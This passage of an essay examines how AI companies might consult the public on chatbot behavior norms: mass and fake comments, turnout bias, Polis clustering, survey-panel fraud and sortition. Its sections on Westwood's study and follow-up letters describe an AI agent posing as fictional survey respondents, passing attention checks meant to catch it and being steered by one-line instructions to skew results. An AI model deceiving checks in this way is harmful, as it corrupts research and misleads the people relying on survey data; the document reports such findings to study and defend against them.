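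Scholars disagree about whether the number of comments should matter. Richard Pierce, another legal scholar who filed a statement with the ACUS recommendation, blames the whole problem on the mistaken belief that rulemaking is a public vote. Pierce sees no value in comments that merely state support or opposition, and wants agencies to tell the public so. Mendelson agrees that rulemaking is not a vote but thinks Pierce goes too far, because many regulations turn on values as well as facts. The Coast Guard once planned live-fire zones for weapons practice on the Great Lakes and eventually abandoned them. Mendelson argues that it would have discovered the public's resistance much earlier if it had seriously sought comment. Mendelson would treat a flood of similar comments as a "yellow flag", a reason to find out who is upset and how strongly they feel. That seems right to me, but it works only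 if the sponsor does find out, since a purchased flood looks the same until someone investigates.

### Reject, label, group or verify

ACUS took no position on that dispute in 2021. Its nonbinding recommendation distinguishes three kinds of comment that agencies tend to lump together. Mass comments are those that members of the public submit in large volumes, including organized identical letters. Computer-generated comments are those whose substance is written by software rather than a human. Falsely attributed comments carry the name of someone who did not submit them. A single comment can be all three, but each kind raises a different concern, and no single response suits them all.

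| Option | Best suited to | Cost to privacy | Cost to access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | Bot submissions with no person behind them | Low, if the sponsor uses records it already holds | High for people it flags wrongly, who may never find out |
| Label | Suspected AI text, disputed authorship | Low, unless a public label sits beside a real name | Low, though staff may read labeled comments less carefully |
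| Group | Form letters, repeated arguments | None | Low, if senders can confirm that their comment arrived |
| Verify identity first | Stolen and invented names | High, because the sponsor learns who holds which opinion | High for people without documents or with reason to fear exposure |

ACUS favors grouping mass comments. An agency may post one example of an identical letter if it explains the practice and counts the copies in any total it reports. The Environmental Protection Agency already does this. For its recent rule on which waters federal law protects, it lists 121,798 comments received and 2,095 posted, and 47 of the posted records each represent a mass campaign.

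ACUS advises agencies to label or separately store any computer-generated comments they can identify, and to note this in the docket, the public file on the rule. It also says that people who find their names on comments they never sent should be able to have those comments removed or anonymized, even after the deadline. An agency that relies on a comment it knows to be falsely attributed should publish an anonymized version. This last provision follows from the rule on substance, because a false name does not make an argument unsound, except in the case of testimony, which has no value if the witness does not exist.

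Pressure to reject AI-generated comments outright has grown since then. Some agencies were considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have generated, according to a June 2026 Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). California State Senator Christopher Cabaldon has introduced SB 1159, a bill that would let public agencies ignore AI-generated feedback. Such measures depend on distinguishing comments generated by AI from those people wrote with its help, which current detectors cannot do reliably.

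Verification avoids that difficulty, and South Coast is considering it for all submissions. Critics worry that some people would stop commenting. Kelly Hickler, a planner who advises on public engagement, told Planning Magazine that people fear data leaks, and suggests asking for no more than a ZIP code. That keeps the process easy but stops few fakes, since marketing lists include ZIP codes. Nader Afzalan, who teaches at Berkeley, suggests verifying people first and then letting them comment anonymously. This hides their identities from readers, though they still have to trust whoever verifies them.

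Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026) describes ACUS's return to the subject with a new project on how agencies receive, analyze and answer comments, including with AI tools. The public can submit views until 28 December 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Feds Adopt Tips to Make Bureaucracy Slightly Less Clunky* (2026), and the project's consultants are due to take part in a full ACUS meeting in December 2027 or June 2028. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already uses generative AI to analyze comments, and former officials quoted by the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* warn that courts may overturn decisions made with such tools.

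### Comments on a company's model rules

An AI company that invites comments on its behavior norms has no legal duty to read them, and no court will review whether it answered significant points. It can adopt the duty voluntarily by publishing the main arguments it received and its reply to each. Much of the incentive to manufacture large numbers of comments would disappear if the company also said in the open call that it will not count them, and kept to that even when the total favored its own draft.

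An AI company can easily adopt the grouping and labeling that agencies use. Rejecting AI-written text would be odd for a company that sells a writing assistant, and would penalize its own customers. Asking on the form whether commenters used a template or AI help would give staff some context, although dishonest senders will lie. Verifying every commenter is technically easier for the company than for an agency, because many commenters already have accounts. But requiring an account would shut out people who avoid the product, some of whom have the strongest objections to it, and would let the company connect a person's opinions to their chat history.

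Staff can limit verification to the few comments where identity matters. If one person's story is about to change a rule, somebody should speak to that person first. This requires a handful of conversations instead of thousands of identity checks.

Mendelson's objection applies more strongly here than in most rulemaking. Whether a chatbot should lecture a would-be tobacco entrepreneur is mostly a question of values, and a company that accepted only data would have to disregard most comments. The company may reasonably want to know how many people hold each view, but it cannot learn that from an open comment form, however well it cleans the responses.

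## Opt-in participation and mobilized turnout

Even when every response to a feedback form is genuine, people with strong views, spare time or an organization behind them are more likely to respond than others. The same is true of online votes and any other opt-in process.

### How turnout changes a count

Suppose that a share *p* of the public holds some view. The people who hold it take part at a rate *a*, and everyone else takes part at a rate *b*. The view's share among participants is then:

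*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

The numerator is the fraction of the public that holds the view and takes part, and the denominator is the fraction that takes part.

In a hypothetical city of 100,000 adults, 10% want chatbots to refuse to write violent fiction. If one in ten of them answers a consultation, they submit 1,000 responses. If one in a hundred of the other 90,000 adults answers, they submit 900. The view held by 10% of the city then accounts for 53% of the 1,900 responses.

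Only the ratio of *a* to *b* affects the result. An advertising campaign that doubled both rates would bring in 3,800 responses and still produce 53%, so a large number of responses doesn't make the result reliable. The margin of error for a random sample of 1,900 people is about two percentage points, but the result in this example is off by 43 points.

Suppose a minority view is held by a share *p* of the population, and its holders participate at rate *a* while everyone else participates at rate *b*. The holders become a majority of participants once *a*/*b* exceeds (1 − *p*)/*p*. If the view has 10% support, its holders must participate at more than nine times the rate of everyone else. If it has 40% support, the ratio only has to exceed 1.5, which one well-timed email to members could achieve.

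The sponsor knows what share of participants holds a view and wants to know the share of the public that does, *p*. It cannot work that out without the turnout rates of people who hold the view and people who don't, and nobody has asked the people who stayed away what they think. It can only calculate a range. If a fraction *r* of the public takes part and a share *s* of the participants holds the view, *p* lies between *rs* (if no nonparticipants hold it) and 1 − *r*(1 − *s*) (if all of them do). With 60% turnout and 80% support, the range is 48% to 88%. If one person in 5,000 takes part, the range runs from almost 0% to almost 100%.

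Turnout can differ greatly between countries. In 2018 the European Commission asked the public whether to stop changing the clocks twice a year, and 84% of the 4.6 million responses favored stopping. Nearly 4% of Germany's population responded, compared with about 0.02% of Britain's, so roughly two-thirds of the responses came from Germany, which had about a sixth of the EU's people. That September, the Commission proposed abolishing the clock changes. The 84% figure mainly reflected the views of the Germans who took part, though most Europeans may well have agreed.

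### The British consultation on copyright and AI

From December 2024 to February 2025 the UK government asked for views on how copyright law should treat the training of AI models. It offered four options. The one it preferred would have let developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. Another would have required a license in every case.

The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts 11,520 responses, including 10,110 from an online survey. An earlier progress statement, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), reports that 88% of survey respondents supported licensing in all cases, 7% supported leaving the law unchanged, 3% supported the government's preferred option, and 0.5% supported a broad exception with no opt-out.

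More than 3,000 responses used template letters or template survey answers distributed by interested organizations. Removing them would have changed little, because even if all of them came through the online survey and backed licensing, the 88% support for licensing would fall only to a little over 80%. The main distortion came from who had a reason to respond. Most responses reflected the views of copyright owners and the creative industries, and the department said this partly explained the distribution of preferences.

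Britain has roughly 54 million adults, so the survey received about one response for every 5,000 of them. If half the public favored licensing in all cases, supporters would have to respond at a little over 7 times the rate of everyone else to produce the 88% result. If 30% favored it, they would have to respond at 17 times the rate. Both ratios are plausible, because supporters include illustrators and musicians who fear for their income, while most other people have never thought about the subject.

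TechRadar's *The UK government gets it spectacularly wrong on AI* has a headline claiming that just 3% of the public agreed with the government. The article's first line correctly attributes the figure to respondents, but many readers will have seen only the headline.

About 80 officials read every submission without AI tools, recorded the themes and reported preferences by sector. Most technology companies favored one of the two exceptions, a preference barely visible in the overall percentages.

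In March 2026 the government dropped its preferred option, citing the strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, the speed of change in AI and developments abroad. It postponed any reform and said it would gather more evidence, so the creative industries did not get what they had asked for either. Some respondents from AI and research had also objected to the preferred option because they thought it was stricter than the rules in other countries. Mobilized turnout probably helped defeat the option, but it is hard to call that capture when both sides had objected.

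### Two American requests for comment

In early 2025 the White House asked for ideas for a national AI action plan. NITRD, the federal program that coordinates research on computing, has published 10,068 responses. IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, found that about 755 came from organizations and the vast majority from concerned individuals.

The White House (2025) said that the "huge volume" of comments reflected Americans' deep interest in the future of AI. The number of comments does not support even this modest claim. There was about one response for every 26,000 American adults, and a small, worried minority could have produced all of them. IAPP similarly treated the comments as evidence of public opinion by comparing them with the administration's priorities under a heading about "public sentiment".

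The second request was directly about how AI models should answer. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement on accuracy in AI systems. The FTC says a company could be deceiving consumers if it distorts its system's output to serve undisclosed ideological aims. The statement would in effect set a standard of behavior for every chatbot sold in the United States.

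TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy think tank, had urged the FTC to take public comments, quoting the Justice Department's view that they give an agency more complete information than it could gather alone. Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026) predicted that the FTC would mostly ignore the comments, though they would still matter for the record. The previous December, President Trump had ordered the FTC to issue a statement on the subject, which gave it little room to be persuaded. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal, arguing that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth.

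On 20 July, eleven days before the deadline, the Federal Register entry for the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) showed 40 comments. Comments from 41 like-minded people would have outnumbered them. At the deadline, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) filed a joint comment from 21 attorneys general, whose jurisdictions hold more than 40% of the US population. A count of comments would give it the same weight as a single sentence from one chatbot user.

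### Who does the mobilizing

People are more likely to take part if somebody asks them to, so a funder can raise one side's turnout by paying for outreach to its supporters. Groups in AI policy disputes have often obscured who was funding them. Nobody has shown that any of the groups below organized turnout for a consultation on how AI should behave, but they have the money and methods to do it.

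The best-documented case is the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, which asked child-safety groups to endorse a set of policies without mentioning that OpenAI was funding it. Wilkins, in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*, reports that at least two organizations withdrew their support after finding out. The funding was on the public record, since OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), filed with California in January, lists the coalition with the words "sponsored by OpenAI" in its name. But that disclosure did little for people who received an email from a group with a reassuring name and had no reason to look it up in a state register.

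Build American AI is less transparent because it is a nonprofit that runs advertisements on policy issues, so it does not have to name its donors. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes it as an offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports the AI industry. Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) summarizes a WIRED investigation, which found that Build American AI had used vendors to place undisclosed advertisements with left-of-center influencers on TikTok and Instagram. Tech Oversight Project campaigns against large technology companies, and its headline overstates the facts. According to the newsletter Obsolete, OpenAI told WIRED that it had no corporate affiliation with Build American AI or Leading the Future and had given them no funding or other support. That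 denial covers the company, but Model Republic connects Build American AI to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

Acutus, the news site with the untraceable reporter, calls its work independent reporting and offers it free to other publishers. Model Republic ran all 94 of the site's articles through an AI detector, which classified 69% as entirely machine-written and three articles as human-written. Whoever runs the site published 42 of the 94 articles even though its own automated reviewer had marked them as needing revision. A reader persuaded by such an article might send a company a sincere comment in their own words, and no check on the comment would reveal a problem.

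Some groups that want stricter rules for AI also hide donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticizes Public First Action, which supports pro-safety candidates, for funding its super PACs through a nonprofit that can keep its donors' names private. It notes that Leading the Future's super PAC discloses all of its donors.

OpenAI has accused some of its critics of taking money from competitors, but in at least one case the evidence The Decoder describes is thin. OpenAI suspected a critical group of having ties to Elon Musk partly because its chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. The elderly couple who own the house explained that the street used to be called Tesla Street. Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI attorney, said the company wanted transparency about who funds such groups. She also signed the California form that names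 the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition.

### How Polis groups participants

Some sponsors use voting platforms that do more than add up votes. The best known is Polis, the open-source tool used to gather the principles Anthropic later turned into a constitution. Participants can agree with, disagree with or pass on a statement such as "AI should not give medical advice", but they cannot reply to each other's statements.

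The software stores the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, recording 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Few people vote on everything, so it fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It then uses principal component analysis to find the two combinations of statements on which participants differ most, and makes these the axes of a map. People who vote alike end up close together. A clustering algorithm then sorts the points into two to five groups, choosing the number that separates them most cleanly.

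Polis can then find statements that appeal across the groups. For each group, it estimates the chance that a member agrees with a statement as (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2), then multiplies the estimates to get the statement's score. Suppose there are two groups of 450 people, and a statement has 90% support in one and 80% in the other. Its score is about 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. A statement with 95% support in one group and 10% in the other scores less than 0.1.

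This rule makes it harder for a mobilized bloc to get high scores for its own statements. If the bloc forms its own group, adding another thousand members barely changes the score, because each group counts once, whatever its size. But the rule also gives the bloc a veto. Suppose 100 mobilized participants join the 900 above and form a third group, in which only 5% agree with the popular statement. The statement's score falls from 0.72 to about 0.04, even though 77% of all participants still support it.

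A bloc can also change the axes of the opinion map. If a share *q* of voters agrees with a statement and the rest disagree, the variance of the votes is 4*q*(1 − *q*). A bloc that raises support for a statement from 10% to 50% raises the variance from 0.36 to 1, the maximum. Members of a bloc tend to vote the same way on related statements, which makes their issue more likely to become one of the two axes. The map then shows less of what divided people before, and two groups that had disagreed about, say, privacy may merge into one.

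Polis's designers wanted small groups with distinct views to stay visible, and a bloc of real people may be one. The map can also help analysts spot possible coordination, because hundreds of nearly identical voting records will appear as a tight cluster. Analysts can rerun the grouping without that cluster and publish both maps. This is safer than deleting the cluster, because people who sincerely agree about everything look the same on the map as people who followed a list of suggested votes.

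### The case for mobilization

One argument for mobilization is that it shows how strongly people feel. A survey gives an indifferent respondent the same weight as a parent whose child was harmed after talking to a chatbot, but the parent is much more likely to write in or join a campaign. Earlier versions of the US rule on federal grants drew little attention, but the 2026 proposal, which Marcum and Paine describe as putting political priorities ahead of peer review, drew at least 100,000 responses. Officials could reasonably conclude that the proposal had alarmed people who depend on grants.

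Turnout is a poor measure of how strongly people feel, though, because it also depends on which groups have a mailing list. Suppose two groups of 5,000 people each care equally about a proposed norm. One belongs to an association that emails its members, and 20% respond. The other has no association, and 1% respond. The sponsor receives 1,000 responses from the first group and 50 from the second, and could conclude that the first cares twenty times as much.

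Campaigning also seems to be getting more effective. Marcum and Paine found that comments published on Regulations.gov rose from about 279,000 a year in 2008–2015 to 1.52 million a year in 2016–2025, and that the increase did not come from agencies opening more dockets. A few dockets with very large, mobilized responses account for most of the comments. A large total is therefore weaker evidence of unusual public anger than it was fifteen years ago. A sponsor that wants to know how much an issue matters to people would do better to ask them, for example by having them rank it against others.

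Mobilization also brings in people whom the decision will affect. A random sample of 1,000 British adults would include only a few professional illustrators, whereas many creators responded to the copyright consultation. But mobilization mostly brings in people with a lot to lose. The UK government noted that the researchers, cultural institutions and other AI users who responded might not reflect the full range of sectors that use AI. Someone who would gain a slightly better chatbot from looser copyright rules has little reason to spend an evening on a consultation, and no organization is likely to ask them to.

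The hardest objection to answer is that people have a right to organize, petition and speak together. A sponsor that discounted union members' responses because their union had asked them to respond would penalize them for belonging to it. Farrell and Han's defense of organized publics supports a similar conclusion.

People have a right to speak, but that does not entitle them to represent those who said nothing. Nearly 9,000 respondents to the British survey wanted licensing in all cases. This is a good reason to study their arguments, but it does not show what the other 54 million adults wanted.

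### Reporting an opt-in result

A company that consults openly on its behavior norms can report the number of responses for each position, say how it publicized the consultation, and break the results down by type of respondent, as the British officials did. It can also give each organization that helps publicize the consultation its own link to the form. If 1,000 of 1,900 responses arrive through one association's link, readers can see where the majority came from without the company needing to know anyone's name.

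Links are easy to forward or avoid, so the form should also ask who suggested that the person take part. Most people have no reason to lie about this, but they can only report what they know. The child-safety groups that endorsed OpenAI's coalition, for example, would have truthfully named the coalition, but their answers would not have revealed who had paid for it. The company would have to ask the organizations that participants name about their funding and publish the answers.

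## Recruiting participants through online survey panels

A sponsor that wants to know what the whole public thinks can pay a company to find participants instead of waiting for them to turn up. Most of these companies use a survey panel, a standing list of people who answer surveys for pay. A panel makes mobilization harder because only invited panelists can open the survey, so a union can't just send its members a link. It also brings in people who have no strong feelings about chatbots and take part for the fee. But the fee gives some people and companies a reason to fake answers.

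### What a sponsor buys

A client ordering 1,000 respondents from a panel company specifies who qualifies, how long the survey takes and the payment for each completed questionnaire. The client usually sets quotas too, such as 510 women and 490 men. The company invites panelists who seem to fit, asks them screening questions, and closes each quota when it is full.

A direct panel, such as Prolific or CloudResearch Connect, signs up its own members and keeps a record of their past surveys. A marketplace passes the order to many outside suppliers, and the sponsor may never learn which of them found a particular respondent. Hybrid companies combine the two approaches. In all three, people mostly volunteer to join.

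Companies that run address-based panels draw home addresses at random and invite the people who live there, so an interest group can't enroll its supporters. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) used one such panel, Ipsos's KnowledgePanel, to ask 2,021 American adults about their use of AI in March 2026.

Anthropic's 2025 interviews needed no panel because the company questioned its own users. The 2023 vote on principles and Meta's Community Forums did recruit participants, and Meta's forums used representative samples. A sample described as "representative" could come from either a marketplace or an address-based panel. The two can fill quotas for age, sex and region equally well, and their samples would look alike in a published summary. Sponsors should name the supplier and say how it finds its panelists.

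### Respondents who pose as someone else

Panels generally pay only people who qualify for a survey and finish it, so some panelists claim to qualify when they don't. Others click through without reading. In 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published a survey in which some Americans said they had drunk or gargled diluted bleach to prevent COVID-19. Litman, Rosen and colleagues (2023), in *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?*, repeated the questions with nearly 1,300 people and again found about 4% reporting each dangerous practice. But 3% to 7% of respondents to this online survey also said that they had never used the internet or that they had suffered a fatal heart attack. Once the researchers removed careless respondents and those who said yes to everything, no reports of drinking bleach remained.

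A sponsor surveying people about AI could make the same mistake. If 4% of panel members said that a chatbot had urged them to hurt somebody, the true figure could be 4% or close to zero.

Researchers have often blamed such answers on bots. In 2022, two psychologists concluded that humans gave fewer than 3% of the responses to their survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes later work that points to people instead. Leib Litman, who co-founded CloudResearch, and colleagues showed pictures of everyday objects to Mechanical Turk workers with a record of providing bad data. When an object had different names in American and Indian English, 96% of these workers gave the Indian one, such as "brinjal" for eggplant. The team then interviewed workers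 suspected of being bots by video and found that they were people. It also found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold Mechanical Turk accounts.

### Op4G and Slice

Panel suppliers can also commit fraud. Op4G ("Opinions for Good") was a New Hampshire company that let panelists share their pay with a charity. Its senior staff agreed in about 2014 to fabricate survey data to raise revenue, according to the *Plea Agreement* (2025) with Ryan Stoudt, a former Op4G sales executive, in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire.

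They recruited employees, relatives and friends, whom they called "ants," to take the same surveys repeatedly while posing as different people. The ants worked from the United States, Serbia, India, Brazil and elsewhere. In March 2020 Stoudt emailed colleagues about a survey of people with psoriasis or psoriatic arthritis who took a particular class of drugs. The email listed a payout of $6 and a target of 10,000 completed surveys.

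Some clients threw out surveys that were finished too quickly or came repeatedly from one IP address. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Third Man Pleads Guilty*, the conspirators got around these checks by coaching their survey takers, known as "ants." They told the ants how long to spend on each survey and how to answer the entry questions, and instructed them to hide their locations with VPNs. They sometimes mixed the ants' answers with genuine ones, a practice they called "scrambling the eggs."

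From about 2018, the operation moved to a new company, Slice. Between 2014 and early 2025, the two companies billed clients more than $10 million for work that included fabricated answers. In the later years, such work helped generate about 90% of their revenue.

The U.S. Department of Justice announced the indictment of eight people in April 2025. By March 2026, Stoudt, Frank Hayden and Daniel Harriman had pleaded guilty. Frank Nappo did so in August, according to WZID's *Rye man pleads guilty in multi-million dollar fraud scheme* (2026). The article reports at least 64 alleged victims, including Google. The court had scheduled sentencing for the first three in May and June 2026, but press accounts from August mention only guilty pleas, not sentences. Stoudt accepted shared liability for at least $9.5 million in restitution.

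Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a ‘gut punch’ for researchers* (2026) credits an insider, Kristen Tripphahn, who joined Op4G as chief operating officer in 2022, with exposing the scheme. The clients' own checks had not stopped it in eight years.

David Victorson, a psychologist at Northwestern University, had used Op4G for a study of mindfulness. An FBI agent told him that some of the company's data were real but that nobody could say how much of his study's data was fake. Victorson's team discarded all of it and collected the data again. The numbers changed slightly, and the main findings held. That is mildly reassuring about the damage this kind of fraud does, but it is one study, and the original sample may have contained few fake responses.

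### Westwood's synthetic respondent

The Op4G scheme had to pay a person for every fake survey. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, tested whether an AI agent could do the same work. His paper, *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in November 2025. He gave the agent a new fictional identity for each run, with an age, education, income, home state and party.

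Attention checks are questions that test whether a respondent is reading, for example by telling them which option to choose. The agent answered 20 of them in each of 300 runs and made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%. One question told humans to type 17 and AI models to type the first digits of pi, and the agent typed 17 every time. Westwood also tried tasks that are easy for a language model and hard for most people, such as quoting the Constitution exactly. The agent declined 97.7% of them.

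Its disguise had flaws. It named 74.8% of state capitals correctly, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for a typical person.

Westwood then tested whether a short instruction could steer the answers. Without one, 86.3% of the synthetic respondents named China as America's main military rival. A one-sentence instruction never to answer negatively about China cut that share to 11.7%. An instruction to favor the Republicans raised their candidate's share of the 2028 presidential vote from 38.3% to 97.3%. The synthetic respondents' party membership hardly changed, so a pollster who checked only the balance of Democrats and Republicans would not have detected the manipulation.

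The paper's most quoted result is based on seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which had an average of 1,599 respondents. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake answers for one candidate, depending on the poll, would have changed who was ahead. The numbers are this small because the race was nearly tied.

Nobody planted fake answers in those polls. Westwood notes that an attacker would need to obtain panel accounts and have them selected for the survey, and that address-based samples are probably immune. Most of the experiments collected the agent's answers directly instead of having it fill in web forms. They show that a model can write answers that pass the usual checks, so passing those checks is poor evidence that a respondent is human, but they don't measure how often such an agent would get into a commercial panel.

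### The dispute over how many respondents are AI

In early 2026, PNAS published a letter from Van der Stigchel and colleagues suggesting that bots might already have entered one of their datasets, collected through Prolific. It also published a reply from Westwood and Samuel Frederick, who wrote that contamination was real and substantial.

The first letter relied partly on unusual response times as evidence of bots. Chetverikov (2026) argued in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* that such times do not imply bots, and Van der Stigchel and colleagues accepted this in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*. They kept their warning, though, and posted videos of AI agents completing three common kinds of online experiment.

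Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) make a broader objection in *Reply to Westwood*, a letter they posted themselves after PNAS rejected it in May. They argue that people in this debate confuse a person who gets help from a chatbot, an agent that completes a survey when given a link, and an agent that operates inside a managed panel with no human involved. Westwood demonstrated the second case. An agent inside a panel would also need a credible account history and have to get past device checks and searches for coordinated behavior over many surveys. Litman makes the same point by comparing a piggy bank with a bank vault.

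This is a strong objection to any claim that AI agents have already overrun the panels. It is weaker against the claim that they could, because the main evidence that panels would catch them comes from the panel companies. Andrew Gordon, who co-wrote the letter, works for Prolific, and his co-author David Rothschild used to advise it. The letter's complaint that Westwood withheld the code is overstated, because Westwood published the code that generates the answers and held back only the scripts that enter them into a survey site.

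Gordon also led the largest direct test so far, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), which recruited 5,200 respondents through ten platforms. The study's AI detector flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and 1% or less on every other platform. The flagged respondents on Mechanical Turk looked more like older scripted bots than chatbots, because their answers were poor, while chatbots that took the same survey outperformed the humans on nearly every measure.

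In the study, direct panels did better than hybrids, and hybrids better than marketplaces, on almost all measures of quality. This gap in the quality of human answers was several times larger than the effect of AI. Direct panels cost more per answer but less per usable answer.

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded the study and built the detector, that two authors work for the company and that a third once advised it. Prolific is a direct panel, so both headline findings suit its business. They may still be right, but they depend heavily on the detector, which outside researchers cannot examine. In a trial, it caught all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by humans. That result is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 2.4%, so the 1% could consist entirely of false alarms.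 The trial used ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity and Prolific's own agent, and an agent built to evade the detector might do better.

University researchers reported higher figures. The Association for Psychological Science describes results from a preprint of *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026), which PNAS published in October. About 2% of verified humans failed the study's AI-detection tests, compared with 6% of respondents on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch and 40% on Mechanical Turk. If real panelists fail as often as the verified humans and AI agents always fail, then about 4%, 8% and 39% of the respondents were agents. Both assumptions are uncertain, because bored panelists may fail more often and good agents may pass. Recruitment could also explain part of the gap between the two studies, because Gordon's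 team used only participants with high approval ratings.

In *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, a commentary on Zhang's study, Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) attribute the agents to survey participants who want to earn a few dollars without doing the work. Many more participants seem to use a chatbot for part of a survey. In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) describe a pilot on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. Copying text doesn't prove AI use, but some of the answers plainly came from a chatbot. For the main study the team blocked pasting and added bot checks, but 4.7% of participants still tried to copy or paste. A few passed every check and gave identical nonsensical answers.

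This kind of help is a particular problem in a consultation about how AI should behave. If a panelist asks a chatbot how chatbots should handle questions about suicide and pastes in the reply, the sponsor receives an AI developer's existing policy as if it were public opinion. If the panelist uses the sponsor's own chatbot, the sponsor is paying for an answer that reflects its own policy.

### Fraud for pay and fraud to move a result

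People who fake answers for money usually don't care what the survey finds. People who want to change the finding care about little else. If a share *f* of the respondents is fake, a share *g* of the fakes supports a proposal, and a share *s* of the real respondents does, the survey will report support of:

(1 − *f*)*s* + *fg*

Suppose that 10% of respondents are fake and answer yes-or-no questions at random, so that half of them say yes (*g* = 50%). A proposal with 80% support among real people will show 77%, and one with 4% support will show 8.6%. Random answers pull every result toward 50%, which matters little for popular proposals but can double the apparent support for fringe ones. An interest group that controlled the same fakes could choose *g*. It could cut the 80% to 72% by having them all answer no, or raise the 4% to 13.6% by having them all answer yes.

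Money-driven fraud can bias results as well as add noise. The workers Litman studied said yes more often than no, perhaps because a yes tends to qualify people for more surveys. AI agents may bias results further without anyone intending it. Westwood ran the agent through an earlier experiment on whether Americans are more willing to attack a country that is not a democracy. It identified the researchers' hypothesis in more than 84% of runs, and its answers fitted the hypothesis by 22 percentage points more than those of the original human participants. In a second experiment, on welfare, the difference was only 3 points. A company whose questions reveal which norm it prefers could therefore get extra agreement from agents whose owners only wanted the fee.

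The evidence of survey fraud committed for money is very strong and includes guilty pleas, video interviews and a retracted paper. The evidence of fraud meant to change a survey's result is so far limited to a laboratory demonstration and a calculation. Nobody appears to have documented an interest group planting respondents in a commercial panel.

Random invitations make it hard for an organized group to get many of its accounts into a survey. If a panel has 100,000 eligible members and picks 1,000 of them at random, a group with 500 accounts can expect to get about five into the survey. To supply 5% of the answers, it would need about 5,000 accounts. A corrupt supplier would not face this obstacle, because its staff control the answers. A supplier willing to fabricate psoriasis patients for money might also be willing to fabricate opinions.

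### What to demand of a supplier

Westwood recommends that buyers ask panel companies how often they recheck members' identities, how many surveys they let each member take, and how many each has taken in the past day, week and month. Other recommended questions are how often each member has failed quality checks or been reported for using AI, and whether members answer from the place where they registered. Westwood would treat a company that won't provide this information as high-risk.

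The survey company Verasight says its members must have a verified phone number with a major US carrier and details that match public records such as the voter file. CloudResearch says members of its Connect panel must show government identification and a matching selfie. These are the companies' own accounts, and *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a 2026 review, concludes that nobody has independently validated such defenses against people trying to beat them. Westwood adds that an identity check at the start can't guarantee that the same person completes the survey.

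Op4G could have answered all of these questions with lies, so a sponsor also needs checks that do not depend on the supplier's honesty.

| Demand | What it can expose | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The original source of every respondent | Bad data from one supplier in a marketplace | A supplier may not know, or may lie |
| All raw responses, including rejected ones, with times and connection records | Repeated answers, shared connections, selective deletion | VPNs and coached respondents can hide the pattern |
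| Half the sample from an unrelated company | A supplier that invents its data | Small differences look like chance |
| Short video calls with a random subset | People who do not exist or do not fit the description | Real people may refuse, and coached ones may pass |

Splitting the order between two panel companies costs little but catches only large problems. With 500 respondents from each company, two honest suppliers could differ by about six percentage points on an evenly divided question by chance alone.

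Video calls are more likely to detect fake respondents. If 10% of 1,000 respondents are fake, a random sample of 50 will include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. If 2% are fake, the chance is about 64%. The sponsor should choose the sample itself and treat a high rate of refusals from one source as a warning. It needs to tell participants about the calls before they join and keep their names separate from their answers, since some will be criticizing the company calling them.

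The contract has to include these terms before the survey starts, along with the sponsor's right to withhold payment until the checks are finished and to publish the supplier's name. A panel company that sells "representative" samples for setting AI behavior norms should be willing to accept them. If none will, the sponsor can pay for an address-based panel or draw participants by lot.

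## Drawing participants by lot

Sortition starts much like an address-based survey panel, with addresses chosen at random. Organizers write to those addresses, then draw the assembly by lottery from the people who accept.

Sortition would work very well if everyone invited accepted. Caragiannis, Micha and Peters (2024), in *Can a Few Decide for Many?*, prove that a purely random group can make decisions for a population almost as well as the whole population could. The group size needed depends on the number of options and the precision wanted, not on the size of the population. In their model, everyone selected takes part, but in practice most people decline, and those who accept differ from those who don't.

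### From the invitations to the final draw

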